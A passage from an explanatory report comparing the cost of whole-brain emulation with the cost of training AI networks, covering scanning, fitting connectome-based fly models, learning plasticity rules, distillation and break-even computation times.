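**10^7 terabytes × $20 per month × 12 months = $2.4 billion a year**

Buying the hardware instead would cost $100–500 million, according to the post. Li and colleagues have compressed brain images 128-fold without making them harder to trace, so a hundredfold reduction is reasonable.

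The finished wiring diagram would need about two petabytes, 5,000 times less than the compressed images. A team could save most of the storage cost by tracing the wiring in each batch of images as it arrives and then deleting the images. Zanichelli and colleagues advise against this for the first brains, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation will need.

### Paying again for every brain

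One scan can produce any number of copies, but they are all copies of the same person. A company that has scanned a lawyer and also wants an engineer must pay for a second scan or retrain a copy of the lawyer, whereas a single training run can teach a network both jobs.

Later scans would cost less than the first, since the microscopes would already be there. Schons expects the second and later human wiring diagrams to cost tens of billions of dollars each, compared with about $100 billion for the first. For mice, Payne thinks the cost could eventually fall to tens of millions of dollars or even $10 million. But each new brain still needs its own chemicals, microscope time and storage. Adding microscopes speeds up the imaging, but by the post's estimate the chemical preparation would take several weeks however much a team spent.

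Scanning also destroys the brain. If a training run fails, developers lose time and money, but they still have the data and can start again. A scanning team has only one brain per person, and if the tissue tears or swells unevenly, some of that person's memories may be lost.

The same is true of information the team didn't think to collect. Suppose researchers scan someone's brain and later discover that synaptic strength depends on a protein they never stained. The post treats this loss as permanent, which is right for methods that shave or burn away each layer after imaging it. Other methods keep the sections, so researchers may be able to stain them for the protein later if it has survived.

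Software might also recover part of what is missing. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue alone, and it was highly accurate on images it hadn't seen. But researchers can train such a network only after staining the protein in other tissue, and it can't find a protein whose presence isn't reflected in the shape of a synapse.

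Practicing on animals is the safest way to find out what a scan must include. The post recommends scanning and emulating at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before attempting a human. By current estimates, each would cost between $10 million and $22 billion, and the cost of the first human emulation should include these trials.

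## How much fitting is left to do after the scan?

A scan gives an emulation's builders a wiring diagram and perhaps the positions of some proteins, which they still have to turn into a program that behaves like a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues write that models often need fitting or training against experimental data before anyone can run them, which can take a lot of computation. They give no general estimate, because the amount depends on the model, the data and the fitting method, and too few researchers have published comparable figures. Their hardware estimates therefore leave out the computation for fitting, *F*.

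Electron microscope images reveal little about ion channels, neuromodulators or the strength of synapses. A scan also captures a single moment, so it can't show the rules by which synapses change as the brain learns.

The direct way to fill these gaps is to measure living neurons. In a patch-clamp recording, a researcher attaches a glass pipette to one cell and measures its currents. Modelers then adjust a model of the cell until it produces similar spikes. They used to do this by hand, but many now use search algorithms or, where the equations allow it, the gradient methods that train neural networks. A recording lasts minutes or hours and usually requires a slice of tissue instead of a whole brain, and the equipment costs roughly $200–500 a day to run. Nobody can measure 86 billion neurons this way, so nearly all the parameters of a human emulation would have to come from measurements of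 other neurons, from training, or from the scan.

### A fly model with one free number

Fruit flies provide the best test so far of how much fitting remains once the wiring diagram is complete. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of a fly's brain with the simple integrate-and-fire equation. They gave every neuron the same resting voltage, firing threshold and time constants, taken from earlier research on flies. The strength of each connection depended on how many synapses it contained. Its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, came from software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from the scan images.

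Shiu and colleagues set the one remaining free parameter, the voltage change that a single synapse causes, to 0.275 millivolts. At that value, activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model needed no other fitting and no training.

The model's response to sugar depended on the wiring. With the real connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation, but after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths, it did so in only 1 of 100. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct.

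This percentage is less impressive than it looks, because 106 of the predictions came from a single screen. The researchers used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the feeding tube lifted. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but only 14 had any effect, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92. Outside the screen, the model was 84% accurate, which is still good with only one adjustable number.

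The model's errors show what the wiring diagram leaves out. Neurons in the model stay silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and the predictions for several inhibitory cells were wrong. The predictions also failed for a cell type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, depending on the receptor, but in the model it always inhibits them. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, the rate of false positives in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

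Fitting took little work here, partly because other laboratories had already measured fly neurons and partly because Shiu and colleagues asked fairly coarse questions, such as whether a neuron fires at all. They don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

### Training the unknown parameters

Seeing motion is harder to model, because the fly has to compare what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago. That comparison depends on how quickly each neuron responds, which a connectome doesn't show. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring of part of the fly's visual system fixed and trained the model's other parameters.

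The network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Assuming that neurons of the same type share the same properties leaves 734 unknown numbers: 65 resting voltages, 65 time constants and 604 connection strengths. Without the wiring data, a network with the same repeating structure would have had about three million unknowns.

Lappalainen and colleagues showed the network clips from the animated film *Sintel* and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small decoder could calculate the motion in the picture from the network's activity. They used no recordings of neurons. They trained 50 such models and compared the predictions with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming, and identified the fly's known motion detectors. Models with random values instead of trained ones still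 did well on brightening and dimming, but poorly on direction of motion.

Training each model took about 250,000 steps, each using four 0.8-second clips, for a total of roughly nine days of simulated vision. If each connection requires six operations per time step, as each parameter in a language model does per token, the fly network itself used less than 10^15 FLOP. An H100 could do that in under a second at its advertised speed.

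The same procedure would be far more expensive for a human brain. Suppose the moderately detailed emulation from the 2025 report also needed nine days of simulated experience, and that training costs three times as much as running:

**1.4×10^19 FLOP/s × 8×10^5 seconds × 3 ≈ 3×10^25 FLOP**

This would cost about $140 million if H100s ran at the peak speed of their general-purpose cores. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody has trained a detailed brain model anywhere near this size, and nine days of film clips would hardly be enough to fit every human ability.

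Training can also produce a model that does the task well but whose neurons behave differently from the fly's, and more computation doesn't solve this. In real flies, T4c neurons respond to upward motion. They did the same in one group of the 50 models, but they preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The average error on the motion-detection task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of only 0.4%. A developer who just wants a motion detector could use a model from either group, but an emulation has to match the fly, so someone has to measure the T4c neurons in a living one. Lappalainen and colleagues found that this measurement also determined how two of the cell types that feed into T4c should behave.

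### A fly brain in a simulated body

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected the model from his 2024 study to a simulated body. In the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", a figure many people have since repeated.

The number matches the share of the 164 predictions that were correct in the 2024 study, which modeled the brain without a body. Those predictions were about particular neurons, such as which ones respond to water or make the feeding tube lift. They don't measure how closely the simulated fly behaves like a real one, and Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), reports no score for that.

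According to the account, the program exchanges signals between the brain and a virtual fly body with 87 joints every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. To move the body, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, including two that control steering. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then turn these commands into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They also included the visual model from Lappalainen and colleagues, but it has little effect on behavior so far.

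The simulated fly can't form long-term memories, because the neuron model has no plasticity. Hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing. Eon Systems warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

A trained controller can produce realistic movement even when the brain model doesn't match the body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulation of a worm's brain to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the combination walked like a fly. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the body might walk too. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly is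 "not a full blown copy".

The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon describes imitation training and connections set by hand. Either way, the walking is weak evidence of the brain model's quality. The predictions about feeding and grooming are better evidence, because Shiu and colleagues checked them against living flies.

The same problem arises when researchers train the connectome itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the wiring of a whole fly brain as the structure of a controller and trained it with reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. If a randomly wired network of the same size learned to walk just as well, the controller's success would show that training works without showing that the controller works like a fly.

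### How much can structure predict?

Researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a large brain, so it would help a great deal if they could calculate the missing parameters from the scan. The best evidence that they can comes from a 2021 study of mouse cortex by Holler and colleagues, described in University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*. The team put electrodes into two connected neurons in a slice of tissue, activated one and measured the response in the other. They then measured the synapses between the same two cells with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses produced stronger responses.

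Synapse size is useful because electron microscopes already show it, so builders could estimate the strengths of trillions of synapses without recording from them. The number of synapses may be a poorer guide in mammals than it was in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. In a study of rat cortex by Markram and colleagues, cited in *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, the receiving cell's response varied 20-fold between pairs of cells but depended only weakly on how many synapses connected them. Their simulations suggested that the variation came mainly from differences in how likely each synapse was to release its transmitter. The dye they used hid the details of the synapses, so differences in size could also have contributed.

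Even accurate synaptic strengths don't determine how a neuron behaves. Its conductances (how easily each kind of channel lets ions through) can vary while its activity stays much the same, because extra channels that excite the cell can offset extra channels that quiet it. A model fitted to recorded spikes may therefore produce the right spikes with the wrong channels. It would go wrong later, for instance when the emulated person took a drug that acts on one of those channels. Recording more spikes often doesn't reveal the error, so Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and measure what changes.

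Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though its connectome was mapped 40 years ago, which suggests that wiring alone may not be enough. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the worm's wiring poorly predicted how activity spreads through its nervous system, partly because its neurons also send chemical signals outside their synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that learning the worm's activity purely from data would require almost ten times as many recordings as currently exist.

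### Why plasticity is the hardest part

Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds. Slower changes involve more chemistry and are harder to observe. A burst of spikes can alter a synapse for a few seconds, learning can alter it for hours or longer, and synapses appear and disappear over days and weeks.

Modelers have equations for learning. In one common rule, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaker if the order is reversed. This rule reproduces the results of some laboratory experiments, but simple versions fail when the spikes come at different frequencies or in bursts. More elaborate versions fit those cases too, but it is unclear how well any of them predict how synapses change in a living brain during ordinary activity.

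Testing a rule for how synapses change requires observing the same synapse before and after a change. Researchers can watch some synapses grow and shrink in a living animal through a microscope, but the methods that show a synapse's molecules in detail require dead tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons live in artificial conditions.

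Small errors in these rules could have large effects. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that the brain's moment-to-moment processing tolerates some damage. Learning seems more delicate, since both lack of sleep and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. The 2026 LessWrong post that priced human scans suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would be recognizable at first and then drift away from the original, like someone who has been taking a drug for years. Nobody can check this yet, but such errors would be dangerous because a short test might not reveal them.

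### The price of learning the rules

The same post estimates the cost of measuring plasticity in the laboratory. Technicians would grow human neurons of a known type from stem cells, which takes one to three months. They would stimulate the neurons in a particular chemical environment, wait for a set time, then preserve them and measure their molecules under a microscope. Each measurement would cost about $30–100 in materials and microscope time. It would show the neurons at only one moment, because preservation kills them.

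A million measurements would keep 60 microscopes busy for a year. The post's totals for such a program, and for the alternative of simulating the molecules, are:

| Method | Measurements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10^4 | $5 million |
| Laboratory | 10^6 | $100 million |
| Laboratory | 10^7 | $0.5–1 billion |
| Laboratory | 10^8 | $5–10 billion |
| Molecular simulation | 10^4 | $200 million–$20 billion |
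| Molecular simulation | 10^6 | $20 billion–$2 trillion |

No one knows how many measurements researchers would need. The post suggests that a million might be enough if they can study each type of neuron separately, and that 100 million or more might be necessary if the rules depend heavily on context. With 1,000 types of neuron, for example, a million measurements would allow 1,000 for each type. Testing every combination of three neuromodulators at ten concentrations each would use all 1,000, without varying the stimulus or the waiting time. Researchers would have to find regularities that let them skip most of the combinations.

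A simulation would follow the individual molecules in a small part of a neuron, typically a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on which many synapses sit. The post starts from a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues, which tracked about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds of biological time and took about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Plasticity takes minutes to hours, so the post multiplies this by 100 to 1,000, and then by another 10 to 100 for the chemistry that Bartol and colleagues left out. It assumes that one H100 could replace about 100 processor cores, although nobody has yet adapted the software to run on such chips. A single simulated measurement then takes 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, so ten thousand of them would take:

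**10^4 simulations × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP = 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP**

This is 100 to 10,000 times the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP. Working out how synapses learn could therefore take far more computation than a brain performs in 32 years of learning. The high end, 10^28 FLOP, is 20 times the computation xAI used to train Grok 4.

The FLOP figures are probably a few times too high. They imply that each H100 performs about 2.8×10^14 FLOP/s, roughly four times the peak 32-bit speed of its general-purpose cores. The chip's tensor cores are faster, but molecular simulations would be hard to run on them. Correcting for this lowers the range to about 2×10^25 to 2×10^27 FLOP, still well above the lifetime anchor. The dollar figures don't change, because the post calculates them from chip-hours.

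A simulation shows every molecule at every moment, so according to the post, one simulation might replace 10 to 100 laboratory measurements. Ten thousand simulations would then be worth 10^5 to 10^6 measurements, which a laboratory could make for $100 million or less. Experiments are therefore cheaper for now, but better algorithms could make simulations much cheaper, while neurons will still take months to mature. Simulations also need experimental data, such as how quickly particular molecules bind to each other.

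### Testing the result

Builders also have to test the fitted model against data they didn't use to fit it. In ZAPBench, a benchmark for models of larval zebrafish, a model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and must predict the next 30 seconds. Builders can't expect perfect predictions, because even a real brain doesn't respond identically each time. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed accepting errors smaller than this natural variation.

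Thirty seconds is too short to expose a wrong learning rule. To find one, researchers would have to check whether an emulated mouse learns a maze over days or weeks as a real one does. Scanning kills the mouse, so they would have to compare emulations of some mice with the later behavior of others, which means scanning several brains. A cautious team might then repeat the trials on monkeys.

These tests also require running the emulations. At $80,000 an hour, running a human emulation in real time for a month would cost about $58 million. If the team found a mistake, it would have to correct the model and run it again.

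### Once for the field, or once for each person?

If people differ mainly in how their neurons are connected, and their neurons follow the same rules, the field has to do the laboratory measurements, molecular simulations and animal trials only once. Shiu and colleagues made a similar assumption when they built their model with values measured in other flies.

Some differences between people are genetic, however. Changing one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. Researchers who had derived the rules by simulation could rerun the relevant parts with a particular person's proteins. Those who had relied on experiments might have to grow neurons from that person's cells and repeat some of the measurements. Ten thousand measurements would cost $300,000 to $1 million once the laboratory existed, much less than any current estimate for scanning a human brain.

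Researchers would also need to check each emulation against the person it copies, using recordings made before death. The most practical method for the whole brain is functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen and costs about $1,000 an hour. The most intensive studies have recorded about 200 hours per person, so a similar effort would cost around $200,000. But even a sharp functional MRI image averages over tens of thousands of neurons at each point. Researchers might be able to detect that an emulation was badly wrong, but they would probably miss an error that slowly changed the person's character.

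## What does it cost an emulation to learn more, or to be compressed?

An emulation that needs a skill the original person lacked when scanned has to learn it as that person would have, through experience. An hour of study therefore takes as much computation as an hour of work.

At 6×10^17 FLOP/s, a plausible rate for an event-driven emulation, a year of the emulation's own time takes:

**6×10^17 FLOP/s × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP**

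Running the time-based version for a year at 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s takes about 4×10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as xAI used to train Grok 4. An emulation that learns would need roughly twice that, because this rate leaves out long-term plasticity.

| Period of learning | FLOP at 6×10^17 per second | FLOP at 1.4×10^19 per second | Cost at human speed | Cost at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
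| One year | 2×10^25 | 4×10^26 | $700 million | $140 million |
| Four-year degree | 8×10^25 | 2×10^27 | $2.8 billion | $560 million |
| Birth to age 32 | 6×10^26 | 1.4×10^28 | $22 billion | $4.4 billion |

The prices are for running the event-driven version on 40,000 H100s, which have enough memory to hold every synapse. They include running it at night while it sleeps, since the brain needs sleep to form memories.

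Retraining could still be cheaper than another scan. Turning an emulated lawyer into an engineer might cost $560 million, while scanning an engineer might cost $4 billion even by an optimistic estimate. But it is cheapest to learn before the scan, when a student needs only tuition and a place to live. Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be younger and better able to learn. At these prices, an early team would have a strong reason to choose somebody who already knew the whole job.

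### Raising an emulation from birth

The last row of the table covers the same 10^9 seconds as the lifetime anchor but shows between 600 and 14,000 times as much computation, because the anchor uses Carlsmith's functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, whereas an emulated child would need the full biological model from its first day.

An emulated childhood and Grok 4's training differ more in cost than in computation. At the lower rate, the childhood takes about as much computation as the training, which would have cost around $800 million. At human speed, the childhood costs $22 billion because most of the chips are there to store synapses and do little arithmetic.

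So if the only other way to get an adult emulation were to raise one, copying an adult would save billions of dollars, far more than the price of 10^24 FLOP. But for work that a network can do, copying saves only the cost of training the network.

Hardly anyone expects emulated childhoods to be common. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, predicted little demand for children, since an employer could copy an adult and teach it something new instead. *Will young ems be created* (2016) says emulated people might have children by simulated sexual reproduction, but that this would probably come later than copying adults, even if it were slightly easier, because children take longer to become productive and so give a lower return on investment. One advantage of emulating embryos is that researchers could use many of them to test many hypotheses. They could afford this only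 for questions they could answer early in development, because raising ten embryos to adulthood would cost at least $44 billion.

### Train one copy, then duplicate it

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes training one emulation for a job and then making as many copies as there are positions, so the training happens only once. In 1994, Hanson had compared this to the software business, where a company recovers a large initial investment by charging more for each copy than it costs to run.

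Employers could also train several copies and keep the best. Hanson expects them to want widely varying results from trainees but consistent results from workers. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes a person who makes hundreds of copies of themselves, has each try a different way to gain a skill, and then duplicates only the most successful.

Training many copies of an emulation and keeping the best gets expensive quickly. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten trainees will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5, for ten times the money. The copies also start out identical, so their results would probably vary less than those of an ordinary class. Trainers could reduce the cost by stopping the weaker attempts early.

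The investment also doesn't last forever. Hanson argues that brains become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so emulations would stop being competitive after a few centuries of their own time. Employers could go back to a younger backup, as Hanson suggested in 1994, but it would lack everything the emulation had learned since.

Training the first copy also takes time. Hanson assumes that emulations can run at anywhere from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, at a cost proportional to the speed. In his scenario, a typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a person and could finish a four-year degree in a day and a half.

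On H100s, the limit is probably closer to five times human speed, so the degree would take almost ten months and a childhood more than six years. Adding chips would help only up to a point, because they have to exchange spikes between simulation steps. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish in a microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and return. At a thousand times, light could travel only 30 meters during a step. Hanson's speeds would therefore require much more compact, purpose-built hardware.

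### Can copies pool what they learn?

An emulation's slow learning would matter less if a thousand copies of it could each study for a day and then combine their knowledge. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed that, at least early on, each emulation would be a sealed box that nobody could merge with another.

The talk describes a plumber who starts each day by making a thousand copies of himself. Each copy spends two hours on a different job, and then all but one end. Customers get 2,000 hours of plumbing, but the survivor remembers only two of them. Hanson expects short-lived copies like these to do most of the work because they cost a half to a third as much as copies that continue, although their employers lose whatever the copies learned on the job.

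In a discussion of Cotra's lifetime anchor, Steven Byrnes imagined ten copies of a model comparable to an eight-year-old's brain, each spending an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a program about baking, or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. He asked whether the copies could then be merged into a single model that had learned all ten things as well as if it had done them one after another.

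A commenter replied that biology provides no evidence against it. Animals can't split and merge, so their evolution wouldn't show whether their way of learning allows it. A single experience is also a noisy guide to how a brain should change, so averaging over more of them should help. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but he didn't know whether it would shorten 30 years of learning to 15 years or to two. Some lessons have to come in order, since nobody can learn advanced algebra before multiplication.

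Developers already train networks this way. They give many groups of chips the same parameters but different data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, then software averages the results and applies the same update to every copy before the next step. The copies therefore stay identical and don't need to be merged afterward. DeepSeek took less than two months to train V3 on text that would take a person about 150,000 years to read.

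An emulation changes its synapses by the brain's own rules, and two copies start to diverge as soon as their experiences differ. If a synapse changed in only one copy, a merging program could keep the change. If it changed in both, adding the two changes might spoil both memories, because the same neuron can serve different purposes in different copies. A cell that represents a street corner in one copy might represent a hospital corridor in another. Over weeks, the copies would also grow different synapses. Engineers could replace the brain's learning rules with ones that allow averaging, but then the emulation would no longer learn as the original person did.

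Copies can still teach each other in the usual ways. In another of Hanson's examples, a programmer designs a large system, splits into copies that each write one part, and continues as a single copy that tests the whole. That copy has to read the code the others wrote to understand it.

### What the same lesson costs a network

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning V3 on a billion tokens, or about 7,500 books, would take:

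**6 × 3.7×10^10 parameters × 10^9 tokens ≈ 2×10^20 FLOP**

That would cost less than $400 at V3's efficiency. An emulation running at 6×10^17 FLOP/s uses as much computation in about six minutes.

Training a network on 7,500 books doesn't make it good at a profession, and fine-tuning can damage skills it already had. Reinforcement learning costs more, but DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on it to produce R1. That amount would pay to run an emulation at human speed for less than four hours.

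An emulation has the advantage where examples are scarce. A person can learn a company's unwritten habits from a few weeks with a colleague, and an emulation that learns while it works costs no more to run. But running it costs $13 million a week, so the habits would have to be very valuable to justify the expense.

### Teaching a smaller network to imitate the emulation

The emulation needs so much computation partly because it simulates biological machinery that a simpler program could replace. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. An engineer could write the same rhythm as a sine function in one line of code. Thirty of the five-compartment neurons from the 2025 scenario need about 10^8 FLOP/s. Calculating a sine 10,000 times a second, at roughly 20 operations each, needs 2×10^5 FLOP/s, which is 500 times less.

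Nobody knows how many of the brain's circuits have such a shortcut, and finding them by hand would take a very long time. Distillation is a way to search for them automatically. Developers record what a large model, the teacher, does in many situations and train a smaller network, the student, to do the same. If a student running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s could match the emulation, it would need 600 to 14,000 times less computation.

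This brings back the training that copying was supposed to avoid. The bill has two parts, assuming that the student goes through each recording once and that training takes three times as much computation as running:

**distillation = (teacher's FLOP/s + 3 × student's FLOP/s) × seconds recorded**

For 10^9 seconds of recordings, the teacher would use 6×10^26 FLOP and the student only 3×10^24. Nearly all of the computation therefore goes to running the emulation, and distillation starts to save computation overall once the student has run for about as long as its teacher did. The total depends on how many seconds of recordings the student needs, which depends on what the developers record.

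Behavior contains little information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people produce only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion. For example, a fast typist might type ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* compares this with high-quality streaming video, which uses about eight million bits per second.

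At that rate, 32 years of behavior comes to at most 10^10 bits. That is a tenth of Byrnes's upper estimate of what a brain learns, and hundreds of thousands of times less than a full list of the brain's connections would take. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise say that the diary their model was trained on contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, since many different brains could have written the same pages.

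The 10-bit figure depends on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that it measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly differently doesn't. A student could learn more from a video of the emulated person's face and hands, though much of the extra data would be about the body.

A recording of neural activity can carry up to about 10^12 bits per second, 100 billion times as much as behavior, if 86 billion neurons each fire about once a second and the developers note each spike to the nearest millisecond. The true figure is lower because neurons often fire together, and the student wouldn't need all the information. Developers could make this recording from an emulation because every spike is already a number in the computer's memory, but nobody can make it in a living brain. According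 to Zanichelli and colleagues, the most neurons anyone has recorded in a mouse is about a million, around 1% of the brain.

Developers could use these recordings to compress the brain one region at a time. They would record every spike that enters and leaves a region, train a small network to produce the outgoing spikes from the incoming ones, and replace the region with that network. The same hour of recordings could train the networks for every region. This works best for regions with clear boundaries and few connections to each other, but many parts of the brain aren't like that.

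The method also affects whether the result counts as an emulation. A student trained only on behavior would be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because it matches what the person does without reproducing the causes. It would probably fail in situations unlike those in its training. A brain compressed region by region would keep some of the original causal structure, so it might still count as an emulation at a coarser level of detail.

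### Why months are harder than seconds

A student that only has to predict the next three seconds gets 1,200 examples from every hour of recording. A thousand examples would cost about $67,000 at human speed. If the student has to learn how the person changes over a month, each example takes a month to record and uses 1.6×10^24 FLOP, more than the lifetime anchor. A thousand of these would cost about $58 billion. Developers could run many emulations at once, but they couldn't divide a month among them, because what happens in the fourth week depends on the first three.

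Small errors also have more time to grow. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance each hour of making a mistake that sends it permanently off course. It would almost certainly get through a day's work but have only about a 48% chance of lasting a month. Some differences between the student and the emulation wouldn't matter, since two runs of the same emulation might also diverge, but developers would have to work out which differences were important.

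The person also learns throughout the month. A student with fixed parameters could imitate a lawyer's habits as they were on the first day, but it would miss how a lost case or a new friend changed them. To capture such changes, the student would have to learn how experience changes the emulation. What it learned could be no more accurate than the emulation's plasticity rules, which are the hardest part to fit.

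For a short task such as drafting a contract clause, developers may not need an emulated teacher, because they can train a network on clauses people have written. An emulation would be most useful for teaching how one particular person changes over the years, which would also be the hardest and most expensive thing for a student network to learn.

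## When is copying a brain cheaper than training a network?

An emulation's builders skip the training run, but the emulation then uses far more computation every second than a network would. The break-even time is how long it can run before the extra computation has used up what its builders saved. Setting the two bills equal, *F* + *S* + *e* × *t* = *T* + *n* × *t*, and solving for the running time gives:

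**break-even time = (T − F − S) / (e − n)**

Without fitting (*F*) and scanning (*S*), which are added below, this is the training compute divided by the difference between the two running rates. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is high for the network's rate (*n*), since one session of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 400 times less. Even Carlsmith's estimate is under 0.2% of the lowest emulation rate in the table below, so *n* hardly affects the result.

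The table uses four rates for the emulation (*e*): 6×10^17 FLOP/s for an event-driven simulation, 10^18 for the spiking network in the 2008 roadmap, 1.4×10^19 for the moderately detailed scenario from 2025, and 10^22 for the 2008 electrophysiology model. Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the training compute of a newer frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3×10^27 FLOP. The break-even times were calculated for this report from these published estimates and are not findings from any of the studies.

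| Training compute avoided (FLOP) | 6×10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor, 10^24 | 19 days | 12 days | 20 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10^24 | 64 days | 38 days | 2.7 days | 5.5 minutes |
| Grok 4, 5×10^26 | 26 years | 16 years | 14 months | 14 hours |
| Newer frontier model, 1.3×10^27 | 69 years | 41 years | 2.9 years | 36 hours |
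| Evolution anchor, 10^41 | 5×10^15 years | 3×10^15 years | 2×10^14 years | 3×10^11 years |

Even the most computationally demanding emulation in the table could run for more than 20 times the age of the universe before using more computation than repeating evolution would. An emulation could run for between a few minutes and a human lifetime before using more than a training run of a size that companies have already carried out.

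Scanning and fitting also take computation, which shortens these times. Tracing the neurons in a human scan would take an estimated 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Even the low estimate cancels the saving in the lifetime row, so in that case emulation never takes less computation than training. For Grok 4, subtracting 10^26 FLOP for tracing and 3×10^25 for fitting reduces the 26 years to about 20. If researchers had to work out the brain's learning rules by simulating molecules, that could take up to an estimated 2×10^27 FLOP, more than the training compute of either frontier model.

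### Adding copies

These times are for one emulation. If *N* copies run at once, they use up the saving *N* times as fast:

**break-even time = (T − F − S) / (N × (e − n))**

Again excluding scanning and fitting, one event-driven emulation breaks even with Grok 4 after 26 years, ten after 2.6 years and 1,000 after about 10 days. In each case the copies do 26 years of work in total, less than one person's career.

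In a 1994 essay for the magazine Extropy, Hanson saw copying as the great economic strength of emulations. But developers can copy a trained network too, so using emulations saves the cost of training only once, while each additional emulation adds to the running cost.

Networks can also spread their fixed costs over far more copies, because each copy needs less hardware. An emulation that keeps every synapse takes about 40,000 H100s. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and could run 17 such emulations if its memory is in proportion. According to a forecast in the 2026 LessWrong post on emulation, the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, enough to run 1,000 emulations if all of them were used for that. Spread over 1,000 copies, a $4 billion scan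 would cost $4 million per copy.

By contrast, Li and Bye estimate that the hardware shipped through 2027 could run enough frontier agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If Grok 4 powered only enough of those agents to match a million employees, its $800 million training cost would come to $800 per employee matched.

Grok 4's developers have also already paid to train it, so an employer who chooses an emulation over an existing network doesn't save the cost of training. For that employer, *T* is only the cost of adapting the network, which might be a few hundred dollars for fine-tuning or a few hundred thousand for reinforcement learning. The table therefore applies only to work that no existing network can do.

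### The same sum in dollars

At $40,000 an hour, one emulation costs about $350 million a year to run. An expansion scan, at the optimistic estimate of $4 billion, costs as much as running the emulation for about 11 years. If the emulation has to keep every synapse, the price doubles to $80,000 an hour, and $4 billion covers less than six years.

Running one frontier agent costs $17,500 to $123,000 a year if it occupies one to seven H200s at $2 an hour each, which is 3,000 to 20,000 times less than the emulation. Smaller models cost even less. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and chips, has a benchmark that measures how many simulated agents a system can handle at once as they work through real coding sessions of up to 200 turns. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results as 1.4 agents per H200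 and 57.5 per GB300, a newer chip. On an H200 at $2 an hour, each agent costs $1.43 an hour.

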